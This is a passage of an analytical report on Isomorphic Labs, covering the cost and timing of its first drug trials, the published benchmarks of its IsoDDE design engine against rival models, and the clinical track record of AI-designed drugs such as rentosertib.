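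The animal results also determine the first human dose. Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight without harm, and dogs tolerate 10. Small animals clear most drugs faster than people, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests dividing the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8 to find the human equivalents, about 8.1 and 5.6 milligrams per kilogram. The developer would normally take the lower figure and divide it by at least ten for safety. A 60-kilogram person would then start on at most about 33 milligrams.

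The rules are looser for advanced cancer, because the patients are already in grave danger. Developers can leave some of the safety studies until later, and they usually give the first doses to patients instead of healthy volunteers. An immunology drug would more often start in healthy people, who gain nothing from it, so regulators want more evidence that it is safe. One of Isomorphic's cancer drugs could therefore reach a first trial sooner than an immunology drug.

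Testing a compound in cells may take only a few milligrams, but animal studies and a first human trial can take kilograms. The manufacturer has to find a process that works at that scale, identify the impurities, and check that the drug doesn't break down in storage. If a later batch contains an impurity that the animals never received, the developer may have to repeat part of the safety testing.

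The developer then sends everything to a regulator. If the FDA doesn't object to an application within 30 days, the trial may begin. Isomorphic told the parliamentary committee that in April 2026 Britain introduced a 14-day assessment route for phase 1 trials. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and hospitals must sign contracts and find participants. In its evidence, the company gave 122 days as the average for commercial trials in Britain.

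Better design can shorten this stage only a little, because a four-week animal study takes four weeks however the developer found the molecule. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, suggested that AI might eventually cut five years from discovery but could not bypass safety trials in people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). Isomorphic hopes that AI will "one day" predict toxicity early enough to shorten the path to trials. For now, it is asking the British government for guidance on how regulators should treat such predictions, so its first drugs will almost certainly need the usual studies.

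### What the first trials would cost

All this costs little compared with the $5 billion round. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that preclinical work and phase 1 together cost $18.9 million for one successful drug, in 2018 dollars. For 20 drugs that comes to $378 million, less than 8% of the round. If prices have doubled since, it would be about 15%. Partners would presumably pay for some of the 20.

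Later trials cost more. Adding phase 2 for all 20 drugs raises the total to about $800 million, and adding phase 3 raises it to nearly $2.6 billion. Most of the drugs would fail along the way, which would reduce the total. The largest costs are also some years away. At the average pace in the same study, a drug that entered phase 1 in early 2027 would start phase 3 towards the end of 2030.

Salaries don't account for the rest either. Isomorphic had about 300 employees when Jaderberg was appointed. Even at an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year, and three times as many would cost $450 million.

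The first human trials, which Hassabis and the press talk about most, are probably among the cheaper planned uses of the money. The company could have paid for them out of the Series B. Unless it plans to finance phase 3 trials itself, most of the $5 billion will probably go on computing, data, laboratories and many more programmes, the uses it has described least precisely.

### A starting date that keeps moving

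In January 2025, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, Reuters reported. Murdoch still sounded confident in July, when he told Nolan that the company was hiring staff for trials and "getting very close", but no trial had begun by the end of the year.

In January 2026 Hassabis moved the target to the end of that year. In a September article quoted by Dina, Jaderberg wrote, "Our preclinical data is helping us to gear up for clinical developments", but that line gave no date. By 17 November, six weeks before the deadline, Hassabis would not give a new date, but he said regulatory submissions were on track and promised news in 2027.

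Isomorphic could keep to its schedule for submissions and still miss the January target, because a submission can come months before a trial. If the company had applied in Britain on the day of the announcement and taken the average 122 days, it would have been ready to start a trial in mid-March 2027.

"On track" could also refer to a revised schedule. Isomorphic has not published its planned submission dates or said which regulator it will approach, so outsiders can't check the claim. The FDA doesn't announce applications to start trials, so the first independent evidence will probably be an entry in a public trial register.

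The company hasn't explained the delays. An animal study may have turned up a problem, a manufacturing process may have failed, or chemists may have found a better molecule and started again with it. Hassabis may also just have been too optimistic, as new drug companies often are. A delay of a year or so is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work.

The delay is more awkward for Isomorphic than for most companies, because speed is a large part of what it sells. In May Jaderberg said the company was finding viable candidates "with unprecedented speed". That may be right, since the delay could have arisen entirely after the design stage. If preclinical work took 31 months, the average given by Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug entering trials at the end of 2026 would have had to begin that work by about May 2024.

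### "Hundreds of drugs a year"

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company is trying to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". In January, according to Lichtenberg, the goal was "dozens of drugs each year". Over the ten months since then, the expected start of the company's first trial has moved later.

The FDA says its drug centre approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. If Hassabis meant approved medicines, 200 a year would be about four times the output of the entire industry in the American market. Most would need at least one large trial. Sertkaya and colleagues give an average of 630 patients for a phase 3 trial, so 200 trials a year would need 126,000 patients annually. Better molecular design would not supply those patients, or the hospitals and doctors to treat them.

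He may have meant drugs that enter human trials. Lichtenberg puts the failure rate for such drugs at about 90%, so 200 a year would eventually lead to around 20 approvals a year. That would still be a lot for one company, equal to 40% of the FDA's total for 2024. Preclinical work and phase 1 for 200 drugs would cost about $3.8 billion a year, again in 2018 dollars, so the whole Series C would last 16 months.

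The aim is much easier to believe if "do" means design on a computer. At two to four days per search, as in the Target D example, one agent running continuously could finish 91 to 182 searches a year, and the company can presumably run many agents at once. Not every search would produce a molecule worth testing, but hundreds of promising designs a year seem achievable.

Hassabis used the word "platform", which suggests that he expects other companies to develop many of the drugs. Isomorphic would then need enough partners willing to pay for the trials. Otherwise it would have to raise far more than $5 billion or leave most of its designs undeveloped.

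## How the drug design engine works and how well it has tested

Other companies will pay to develop Isomorphic's designs only if the designs are good, which depends on how well IsoDDE predicts what a molecule will do. The main public evidence is *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report that Isomorphic Labs released on 10 February, nine months before the Series C. It contains many test results but very little about how the software achieves them.

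### One design cycle

Suppose a team at the company wants to block an enzyme that helps cause an immune disease. Nobody has solved the enzyme's structure, so the team starts with its sequence of 300 amino acids.

IsoDDE first looks for a pocket, a hollow in the protein where a small molecule could bind. The software ranks the protein's 300 amino acids by how likely each is to touch a drug, and a cluster of high-ranking ones marks a pocket. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), this takes seconds and needs only the amino acid sequence. The company has published accuracy figures for this step but not the model's design.

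The team then needs molecules to try, and Isomorphic has disclosed least about where these come from. Jaderberg's September article described a software agent that searches for days, but not how the agent generates molecules or selects what to try next. The February tests cover affinity, pocket-finding and co-folding, in which a model predicts how a protein and an already chosen molecule fit together, but they don't cover the design of new molecules. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* treats co-folding separately from generative methods, which design molecules from scratch.

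For each proposed molecule, IsoDDE predicts the shape the molecule and the enzyme form together and estimates their binding affinity. The team ranks the molecules by affinity and other properties, such as whether they dissolve and can enter cells. Isomorphic has published affinity results, but no comparable figures for solubility or cell entry.

Finally, chemists make perhaps 20 of the best molecules and biologists test them. Investors would learn a lot from the share that perform as predicted, but the company has published no such results apart from the single "Target D" comparison. Morehead, a researcher, called laboratory validation the "ultimate litmus test" in the blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* and noted that Isomorphic had not yet discussed any for the new system.

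### How AlphaFold 3 produces a structure

Jaderberg told Scientific American that the models behind IsoDDE are "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company has no plans to reveal how they work. The method described below is therefore that of its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, and IsoDDE may work differently.

AlphaFold 3 works in two stages, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes these stages as common to most of the models that followed it. The first and larger stage, the trunk, builds a table of relationships. If the enzyme has 300 amino acids and the drug has 30 atoms, the table has 330 rows and 330 columns, or 108,900 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how two of these amino acids or atoms relate, including how close they are likely to be. The trunk goes over the table repeatedly to make the entries consistent. For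 example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C.

The second stage, called diffusion, starts from randomly scattered atoms and uses the table to move them into place. The developers train the network by shifting every atom in a known structure by a random amount and having it predict the original positions. They use both small and very large shifts.

One step of a prediction might go like this. The atoms are typically about 10 ångströms from where they belong. Using the table, the network estimates all the correct positions at once. These early estimates are poor, so the program moves each atom only a fifth of the way towards its estimated position, which reduces the typical error to about 8 ångströms if the estimate is right. It then asks the network for a new estimate. The first steps settle roughly where the drug lies, and the last ones settle details such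 as the angle of a ring. (AlphaFold 3 also adds a little fresh randomness along the way.)

Because the starting positions are random, each run gives a slightly different structure. Researchers commonly generate 25 and keep the one with the model's highest confidence score. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models and found that the structure selected this way was usually not much better than one picked at random from the 25.

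### Small molecules unlike the training data

The table lists the main February results reported in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Some of the figures may have changed, because Isomorphic has since posted a second version of its report. *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper on protein movement, cites that version.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
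|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, hardest cases | Correct structures | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| 334 antibodies with their targets | High-quality structures | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Affinity, FEP+ 4 | Correlation | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Affinity, OpenFE | Correlation | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Affinity, CASP16 | Correlation | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Pockets | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
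| Hidden pockets | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The first row is probably the most important. Co-folding models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of solved structures, and can score well on a new structure by reproducing an old one that resembles it. Škrinjar and colleagues in Basel created the Runs N' Poses benchmark to detect this. They collected 2,600 systems of proteins and small molecules that entered the archive after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and similar models.

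For each system, they then found the closest match in the older data. They scored the similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket that matches by the overlap between the two small molecules in shape and chemical features. If half of the pocket matches and the overlap is 40%, the similarity is 20%. The hardest group contains the systems with a similarity of 0 to 20%.

A prediction has to pass two tests to count as correct. The small molecule must lie within 2 ångströms of its true position, measured by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared error across its atoms. The predicted distances between its atoms and nearby protein atoms must also be mostly right, scoring above 0.8 out of 1.

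The 2-ångström limit is fairly generous. If three atoms are off by 1, 1 and 3 ångströms, the RMSD is 1.9 and the molecule passes, although the third atom may be too far away to form the contact a chemist is relying on. Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) argues that chemists often need an error below 1 ångström. Genesis sells a rival system that does well at that threshold, but the point is fair.

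IsoDDE got half of the hardest cases right, compared with less than a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The group is small, with 76 systems listed on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which hosts a version of the benchmark. At that size, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for IsoDDE and 10 for AlphaFold 3, so chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap. Clinical Laboratory International also reports that the gain was statistically significant in several versions of the dataset.

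The size of the gap is less certain. When Jang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on the low-similarity cases themselves, it got 28.9% right, which would make IsoDDE 1.7 times as accurate instead of 2.1 times. Differences in settings or in the exact list of cases could explain the discrepancy.

Accuracy might also be lower than 50% for a company working on a protein unlike any in the archive, because the hardest group includes known pockets that hold a molecule in an unfamiliar position as well as unfamiliar pockets. Škrinjar and colleagues found that older models usually located the right pocket but misplaced the molecule. Placing a molecule in a known pocket is very common in drug design, so the test is still useful.

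The benchmark also limits overlap with the training data only for models whose structural data stop in September 2021. If a drug company had privately shared with Isomorphic a structure very similar to one of the "hard" cases, that case would have been easy for IsoDDE, and no outsider could tell.

### Antibodies and their targets

An antibody binds its target with several flexible loops. The most variable loop, called CDR-H3, is often responsible for much of the binding and is the hardest to predict. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on 334 antibodies bound to their targets. To limit overlap with the training data, it chose a "low-homology" set, meaning proteins with few closely related sequences in that data.

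Isomorphic measured accuracy with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true contacts a model reproduces with its errors in position. Researchers usually call a prediction acceptable from 0.23, medium from 0.49 and high-quality from 0.8. Isomorphic's headline figure uses the high-quality level, which IsoDDE reached in 39% of cases, 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

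The large multiples partly reflect the strict threshold. On the CDR-H3 loop alone, IsoDDE came within 2 ångströms in 70% of cases, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3 and 43% for Boltz-2, which is a clear improvement but far less than twentyfold.

More computing, with 1,000 random starts for each antibody, raised IsoDDE's share of high-quality structures substantially, to 59%, according to Clinical Laboratory International. This gives a well-funded company a practical reason to buy computing time. About four in ten structures still fell below the high-quality threshold, and a designer working on a new antibody has no solved structure to use to identify them.

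### Binding affinity

Chemists usually express affinity as a dissociation constant, or Kd. This is the concentration of free drug at which half of the target molecules are bound to the drug, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. A Kd of 10 nanomolar is good for an early compound.

Isomorphic mainly compared its engine with FEP+, a free-energy perturbation (FEP) program from the software company Schrödinger. The program simulates the movement of atoms while it gradually turns one drug molecule into another, once inside the protein and once in water. The difference between the two energy changes shows how much more tightly the second molecule binds. The calculation is slow and normally needs an experimental structure to start from.

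The score is the correlation between predicted and measured affinities. It is 1 if the two, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A program that predicted every compound to bind ten times more tightly than it does could still score 1, because the correlation measures how well the predictions match the order and relative spacing of the measured affinities, not whether each prediction is right.

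On the FEP+ 4 benchmark, IsoDDE scored 0.85 against 0.78 for FEP+. On the OpenFE benchmark, it led by only 0.01, which is best treated as a tie. More impressively, IsoDDE did this without experimental structures.

The binding energy is ΔG = RT ln Kd, where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the binding energy makes Kd wrong by a factor of 5.4. Behera (2025) gives 1 kilocalorie per mole as the average accuracy of free-energy calculations on benchmark sets, with many outliers.

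If a program predicts a Kd of 10 nanomolar for compound A and 50 for compound B, their predicted binding energies differ by 0.95 kilocalories per mole. If the error in each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and there is a 25% chance that B binds more tightly than A. A sensible chemist would make both. Halving the error in each prediction would reduce that chance to 9%, and the chemist might then drop B. If the predicted Kds were a hundredfold apart, the original program would get the order wrong only 3% of the time.

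Suppose a chemist has 100 candidate compounds whose true binding energies have a standard deviation of 1 kilocalorie per mole, and can make only one. By the same arithmetic, the best of the 100 would typically bind 69 times as tightly as the average compound. If the chemist chose the top prediction from a program whose predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the true energies, the compound would typically bind about 27 times as tightly as average. A correlation of 0.85 would raise that to about 36 times.

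That is a modest gain, and speed may well matter more. If a faster program with a correlation of 0.85 could score 10,000 such compounds, its first choice would typically bind 250 times as tightly as the average compound, provided its accuracy held up across all of them. But IsoDDE isn't the only fast method. *Narrowing the gap between machine learning scoring functions and free energy perturbation*, a post on the Oxford research group blog BLOPIG, describes a program that approaches the accuracy of FEP+ on closely related compounds and runs about 400,000 times faster.

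Overlap between training and test data is a bigger worry for affinity predictions than for structure predictions. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that "it's very easy to get data leakage" in models of this kind, and that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training and test data. Physics simulations are much less exposed to this problem because they don't learn from a long list of measured affinities. Clinical Laboratory International reports that IsoDDE did about equally well on compounds with low, medium and high similarity to known ones, but without details of the split, it is hard to know how much weight to give that result.

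Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, made a broader complaint, telling Endpoints News that the report gave too little detail about the comparison with physics-based methods and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". He has an obvious commercial interest, but Isomorphic could answer him by publishing its procedure.

Entrants in the CASP16 contest had to predict affinities without seeing the answers. Isomorphic published its CASP16 score more than a year after the contest, so its result doesn't carry the same guarantee that the predictions were made blind.

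### A hidden pocket on cereblon

Some protein pockets are visible only when a drug is in them. Researchers call these pockets cryptic and are interested in them because they may let drugs target proteins that otherwise look too smooth to hold one.

Isomorphic's example is cereblon, the target of thalidomide. For 15 years scientists thought it had one main place for a drug to bind. In 2026 an experimental study found a second, cryptic pocket some way from the first. Given only cereblon's sequence, IsoDDE identified both sites. When Isomorphic also supplied the two drug molecules, IsoDDE placed each in the correct pocket, with errors of 0.12 ångströms for lenalidomide in the first and 0.33 ångströms for SB-405483 in the second.

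The new pocket is a much better test than the old one, which proves little because structures of cereblon with thalidomide-like drugs have been public for years. Walters reported in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Boltz-2 misplaced most molecules that bind outside a protein's main site, putting them in the main site, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from the right place. AstraZeneca researchers had found the same problem in three other models. Walters suggested that this happened because the models' training data included hundreds of structures with a drug in the main site and only a few with one elsewhere.

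IsoDDE avoided that error on cereblon, but Isomorphic selected the example and already knew the answer. IsoDDE's results on larger sets of proteins were weaker. The scores measure precision (the share of the amino acids the model flags that really touch a drug) as the model works down its ranking and finds more of the true ones. A perfect model scores 1. IsoDDE scored 0.75 on pockets in general, well ahead of the open program P2Rank. On cryptic pockets it scored 0.17, which means, very roughly, that five of every six amino acids it flagged were wrong. P2Rank scored 0.10. IsoDDE can therefore sometimes find a cryptic pocket from the sequence alone, but a team would need experiments to know whether it had.

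### How outside scientists judged it

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". Its accuracy on molecules very different from its training data impressed him most, and he took this as a sign that the company had done "something pretty novel". But he complained that "we know nothing of the details". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had "seemed far beyond other groups".

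These strong endorsements come from people with no stake in the company, but they are based on a document. Morehead pointed out that outsiders can't verify the results because Isomorphic offers no way to run the model. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 openly and AlphaFold 3 with restrictions, so IsoDDE continues a trend towards less access. Withholding the model is a reasonable commercial decision for a company that hopes to earn money from drugs, but it leaves investors without private access dependent on the company's own tests.

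The scientists disagreed about how much private data contributed. Diego del Alamo of Takeda raised the possibility that it had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now runs the organisation Boltz, doubted that it had been essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

Isomorphic's answers do not settle the question. Jaderberg said the company has several versions of IsoDDE, and the versions used with partners include different data sources from the version in the report. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, said the company uses public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. He told Endpoints News that the gains came from a "combination of everything", including "some real big changes" to the model's design.

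Some evidence supports Corso's view. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more entries from the public archive than its predecessor, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that this did not seem to help it with unfamiliar cases. More data of the same kind is evidently not enough, but private data is different. Walters noted that drug companies often have hundreds of structures for a single protein, while the public archive usually has a few. A model might learn from the companies' data how small changes to a molecule alter its position, which models learn poorly from the archive.

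The source of IsoDDE's lead matters for the price of the company. If the lead comes from ideas, a rival can rediscover them or hire someone who knows them. If it comes from licensed data, it lasts as long as the licences do, and the data's owners can sell the data to others.

### What rivals have done since

Rivals have narrowed the gap on antibodies. In July 2026, Hua, Ma and colleagues released OpenDDE, a free model that they said reached "IsoDDE-level" accuracy at co-folding (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*). Two months later, Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran OpenDDE and three other models under the same settings. They also tried combining the models by converting the relationship tables from three of them into a form the fourth could use, then averaging all four tables.

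The next table compares scores on FoldBench, a public benchmark. The antibody scores are the share of predictions that were at least acceptable, and the small-molecule scores are the share that were correct.

| Model | Who ran the test | Antibodies | Small molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Isomorphic's comparison figure | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 61.2% |
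| OpenDDE | Hua and colleagues | 70.0% | not given |
| OpenDDE | Jang and colleagues | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| Four models combined, OpenDDE producing the structure | Jang and colleagues | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Four models combined, ESMFold2 producing the structure | Jang and colleagues | 62.9% | 67.7% |

OpenDDE scored almost 11 points lower on antibodies in the KAIST test than in its developers' own test. Different settings may explain the gap, and it doesn't imply bad faith. But it shows how much a developer's figure can shrink when someone else runs the model, and nobody outside Isomorphic can run IsoDDE to check its results.

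The combined models came within 8 points of IsoDDE on antibodies. But on the hardest small molecules in Runs N' Poses, the best combination that Jang and colleagues list got 28.9% right, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone. Hua and colleagues do not claim that OpenDDE is optimised for fitting small molecules into proteins or for ranking them by affinity. So as of September, Isomorphic's clearest published lead was in small molecules unlike those in the training data, the result that had most impressed AlQuraishi.

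Catching up on antibodies was also cheap. Hua and colleagues used about 414,000 GPU hours to train OpenDDE. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $830,000, excluding salaries and failed attempts. A $5 billion round would pay for this about 6,000 times over, so Isomorphic probably does not need the money to train models of this size. Much larger models, private data and laboratory work could cost far more.

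In June, Genesis Molecular AI reported a strong result for its Pearl system on small molecules. The test used structures published by the OpenBind consortium, which show 802 compounds attached to an enzyme from enterovirus A71, a cause of hand, foot and mouth disease. Pearl got 78% of them right when Genesis counted the best of 25 attempts, and 55% when it allowed only one. The second figure is closer to what a chemist would experience, since they wouldn't know which of the 25 was best. The test is hard because an enzyme loop has to move before any of the compounds can fit, but it covers a single protein and Genesis ran it. Isomorphic's February results came too early to include this test, and the two systems can't be ranked from published figures.

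Other rivals have concentrated on design. Chai-2, a proprietary model from Chai Discovery, designs antibodies for a given target. In 2025 the company made up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and tested them in the laboratory. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and half of the targets got at least one that did. IsoDDE's 39% measures how well a model predicts the structures of existing antibodies, so it isn't comparable with these results. Isomorphic's February report doesn't include laboratory tests of newly designed molecules. Corso told Endpoints News in February that a "significantly better" successor to Boltz-2 was coming soon.

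### From binding to a medicine

A structure benchmark contains only molecules known to bind, so it can't show whether a model would identify one that doesn't. A co-folding program will place almost any molecule somewhere on a protein. Škrinjar and colleagues mention a study in which researchers altered pockets so that drugs should no longer fit, and the models still placed the drugs there.

Identifying which molecules will bind to a protein is a separate task. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested co-folding on Mac1, a viral protein. The study's reviewers concluded that co-folding was better at predicting how known binders sit in the protein, while docking, an older method that fits molecules into a fixed protein shape, was better at choosing which new molecules to test. Co-folding also missed rare changes in the protein's shape.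 The study did not include IsoDDE, which may do better.

Even a correct affinity doesn't show what a molecule does once it has attached. Two molecules can bind the same receptor equally tightly while one switches it on and the other blocks it. Affinity also doesn't show how much of the drug will reach the target. The share of target molecules bound to the drug is C / (C + Kd), where C is the concentration of free drug around them. If the imagined enzyme inhibitor has a Kd of 10 nanomolar and reaches 90 nanomolar in the blood, it occupies 90% of the enzyme there. If only 10 nanomolar gets into the diseased tissue, it occupies half of the enzyme there, which may be too little to help.

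Safety depends on what else the drug binds to. Suppose the same inhibitor also binds a protein in the heart, with a predicted Kd of 300 nanomolar. At 90 nanomolar, the drug would occupy 23% of the heart protein, which might be tolerable. If the prediction is wrong by a factor of five, an ordinary error for such calculations, the true Kd could be 60 nanomolar, and the drug would occupy 60%. The design team would also have to think of checking that protein among the thousands in the body, and the liver may turn the drug into molecules the team didn't design.

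And even a safe drug that blocks the enzyme completely will fail if the enzyme has little to do with the disease.

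## How AI-designed drugs have fared in human trials

Only trials in people can show whether acting on a target helps patients. Isomorphic has not yet run one, so the nearest evidence comes from drugs that other companies have found using AI. These have passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, more often than the average drug. In phase 2, which looks for early signs of benefit, they have done about as well as other drugs. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, found that the FDA had approved no AI-designed drug as of July 2026. Of the two strongest candidates, one is awaiting the FDA's decision and the other is awaiting the results of its phase 3 trial.

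### What counts as AI-designed

A company can use AI to choose a target, design a molecule, or find a new use for an existing drug. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted all three, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

In early 2020, the London company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022. Under a broad definition, that makes baricitinib an approved AI drug, but hardly anyone calls it AI-designed because chemists had designed it long before.

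Physics software such as Schrödinger's is harder to classify as AI because it doesn't learn from examples as IsoDDE does. Chemists used it to design zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now under review at the FDA. If the FDA approves it, people will disagree about whether to call it the first AI-designed drug on the market or an ordinary drug designed with good software. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, said in a radio interview that whether AI discovered a given drug is "a debatable issue in its own right", Scientific Computing World reports.

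| Drug | Company | What the software did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | AI chose the target and designed the molecule | In phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Nimbus, now Takeda | Physics simulations helped design a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | AI matched an existing compound to a disease | Dropped |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | AI helped design a molecule for a known target | Dropped |
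| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | AI chose the target | Dropped |

Rentosertib is unusual because AI was used both to find its target and to design the molecule. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that most AI programmes in trials used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both.

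*Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, notes that all the AI-assisted drugs it lists needed extensive chemistry and laboratory testing to reach trials. It warns against treating the list as evidence that AI improves success rates.

### Success rates by phase

About 7.9% of all drugs that enter phase 1 eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Averages for individual phases vary by source. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* puts the historical phase 1 success rate at 40% to 65%. For phase 2, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a figure of 29% from the data company PitchBook, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives about 40%.

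If 52.5% of drugs passed phase 1 (the middle of Dubach's range) and 29% of those passed phase 2, about 15 of every 100 would reach phase 3. Roughly half of those would have to pass phase 3 and win regulatory approval for the overall success rate to be 7.9%.

| Stage | All drugs | AI drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | AI drugs at small companies, Roland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 40–65% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% |
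| Phase 2 | 29–40% | 4 of 10 (40%) | On par with similar companies |
| Phase 3 and review | About 52% (calculated) | No figure | Too few to analyse |

Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. As of 2023, 67 of the 75 were still in trials, so only 24 had phase 1 results and ten had phase 2 results.

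The phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about once in 75 tries. The phase 2 result is much weaker evidence either way. At PitchBook's industry average success rate of 29%, four or more of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time. PitchBook nevertheless contrasted that average with 40% for AI drugs, apparently using the same ten drugs.

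Another reason for caution about phase 1 results is an objection from Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are already less likely. A fair comparison would set AI-designed drugs against conventional drugs for the same kinds of target.

Success rates also depend on how a study defines success. Exscientia, an Oxford company, designed a psychiatric drug called DSP-1181 with a Japanese partner. It appeared safe in phase 1, but development then stopped, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. The drug succeeded if success means that people tolerated it, but not if it means advancing to phase 2. Historical averages usually count drugs that advance, so comparing them with a study that counts safe results will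 make AI look better than it is.

The people who compile these figures also have commercial interests. Jayatunga and her colleagues worked, according to Dimensions, for Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies on subjects including AI. PitchBook sells data to investors, and IQVIA sells services to the companies that run trials. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but an independent count would be better evidence.

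Roland's figures are the most useful update because they cover the latest three years and compare AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. IQVIA verified each programme's use of AI rather than relying on companies' own claims. Roland calls the 75% success rate in phase 1 a substantial advantage but warns that the group is small, without giving its size. If the group had 20 programmes, for example, 15 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. Success rates across the industry did not change.

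Roland found no sign that the extra drugs passing phase 1 all failed in phase 2, which would have made the higher pass rate worth little. The AI programmes did as well in phase 2 as their peers. If AI raised phase 1 success from 52.5% to 75% and left later success rates unchanged, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to 11.3%. With the 88% phase 1 success rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found, it would be 13.2%.

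This would save less money than it might seem, because early failures are the cheapest. If 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 are approved, a company has to start about 12.7 to get one approval, compared with 7.6 at 13.2%. The five drugs it no longer needs would have cost about $96 million, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs for preclinical work and phase 1. The same proportional improvement in phase 2 would save about $150 million, because the company would also run fewer phase 2 trials.

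### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Approved drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper describing this work, reports that the company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

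The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients received one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that they also kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.

Attention focused on a secondary result. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

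That difference is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 180 millilitres (an assumed figure), the standard error of the difference between two such groups would be 60 millilitres. The observed gap of 119 millilitres would then be about two standard errors, which is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. The researchers tested three doses, which gave them more chances to find a good result. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

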